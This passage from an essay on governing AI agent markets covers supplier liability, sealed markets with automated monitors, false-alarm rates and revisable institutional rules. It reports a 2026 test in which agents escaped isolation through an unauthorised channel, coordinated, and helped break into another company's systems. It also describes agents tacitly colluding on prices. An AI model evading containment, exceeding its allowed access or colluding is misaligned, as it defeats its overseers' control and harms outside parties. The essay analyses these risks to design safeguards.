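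Software has no money to pay damages, so in practice the duty would have to fall on the company that supplies the assistant. Users could enforce it in court, but someone who paid $247 for a room instead of $200 won't hire a lawyer over $47. A consumer regulator or many users together would have to bring the cases. Suppliers would have to pay to keep records and defend their assistants' choices, and they might respond with long disclaimers or with assistants that ask permission for everything.

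Kolt doubts that the usual ways of keeping human agents loyal will be enough for AI agents. Incentives, monitoring and penalties are harder to use when an agent makes huge numbers of decisions very quickly and people can't interpret them. Kolt therefore calls for new legal and technical arrangements that make agents' activities visible and make somebody liable for them. Erlei and Meub's experiment gives some support to liability, which was the only rule that brought every customer into the market.

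Designed remedies may be too slow for agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation periods and named arbitrators for expensive commitments, but warns that these work only when transactions happen at human speed. If an agent books a room and resells it within a minute, cancelling the original booking also hurts the new buyer.

Loyalty to an owner also doesn't protect people outside the deal. Even a perfectly loyal assistant will book Ben's noisy party, and a pricing agent that keeps its prices high alongside its rivals' serves its owner well.

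### Partly sealed markets

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), by Tomašev, Franklin and three co-authors, proposes limiting harms that spread by partly sealing agent markets off from the human economy and controlling what agents can bring in and take out. Automated systems would watch the whole market for dangerous patterns and halt trading if necessary. Besides bad prices, the paper covers the risk that many ordinary agents working together might develop abilities that none of them has alone. *Institutional AI* lists other parts of such a design, including identities that agents can't forge, records they can't change, and contracts that run as code.

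*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 OpenAI test in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to work on cybersecurity tasks in isolation. The agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided up the work. About 700 helped break into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. If agents can get out of a test built to isolate them, a market that deliberately lets money and information through will be harder to control.

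Monitoring also produces false alarms. Suppose that 100 out of a million deals are harmful, and that a monitor catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It will raise about 10,100 alarms, but only 95 will be real. If it blocks every flagged deal, it will stop more than 100 honest deals for each harmful one. If people check the alarms first, they lose the speed they automated the monitor to get.

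The market's operator would have to run the controls, and would lose business to rivals with weaker ones unless a government made everyone adopt the same controls. Sealing a market also makes it somewhat less useful, since Ana and Ben need real rooms. Sealing therefore makes the most sense for new kinds of trade whose failures could spread widely, and the least for an agent that books one room with its owner's card.

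### Rules that people can revise

Törnberg proposes a set of principles rather than a single scheme. Participants should contribute to the institutions they benefit from. Those with authority should be answerable for their decisions and allow appeals, and different parties should carry out different functions. Institutions should protect independent judgement and reward people who find errors. Humans should set the goals while agents choose the methods, and everyone should expect to revise the rules.

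Törnberg worked out these rules for scientific research by AI agents, and built a journal, MoltJournal, to try most of them. Some also apply directly to markets. Separating functions would mean the agent that diagnoses a broken boiler doesn't sell the repair. Independent judgement would mean a second opinion comes from a different model. A right of appeal would help a small seller whose listing had been removed by a platform.

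A platform could enforce such rules itself, but it would be a poor judge of appeals against its own decisions, so an outsider needs to hear those. The costs include paying for second opinions and for people to hear appeals. Törnberg also describes how the principles could go wrong. Agents may do the least that a contribution rule accepts, and a system that promotes the best performers may end up giving all the power to a few. Openness can also help agents coordinate when they shouldn't. A public record of every price lets an inspector look for collusion, but it also lets each seller check that its rivals are keeping prices high.

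Since nobody can predict all this, Törnberg wants researchers to put matched groups of agents under different rules and compare the results. This is far easier with agents than with people because researchers can give the same models the same tasks repeatedly. But a rule tested on one version of a model may be unnecessary or inadequate for the next.

Experiments in real markets could provide some of the missing evidence. The 1964 disclosure law covered some companies and not others, which later let economists estimate its effects. A government could copy this by requiring bonds only in agent markets above a certain size. If fraud fell only in those markets and honest sellers stayed, the government would have a case for extending the rule. If honest sellers left and fraud stayed the same, it could drop the rule before every market had built software around it.
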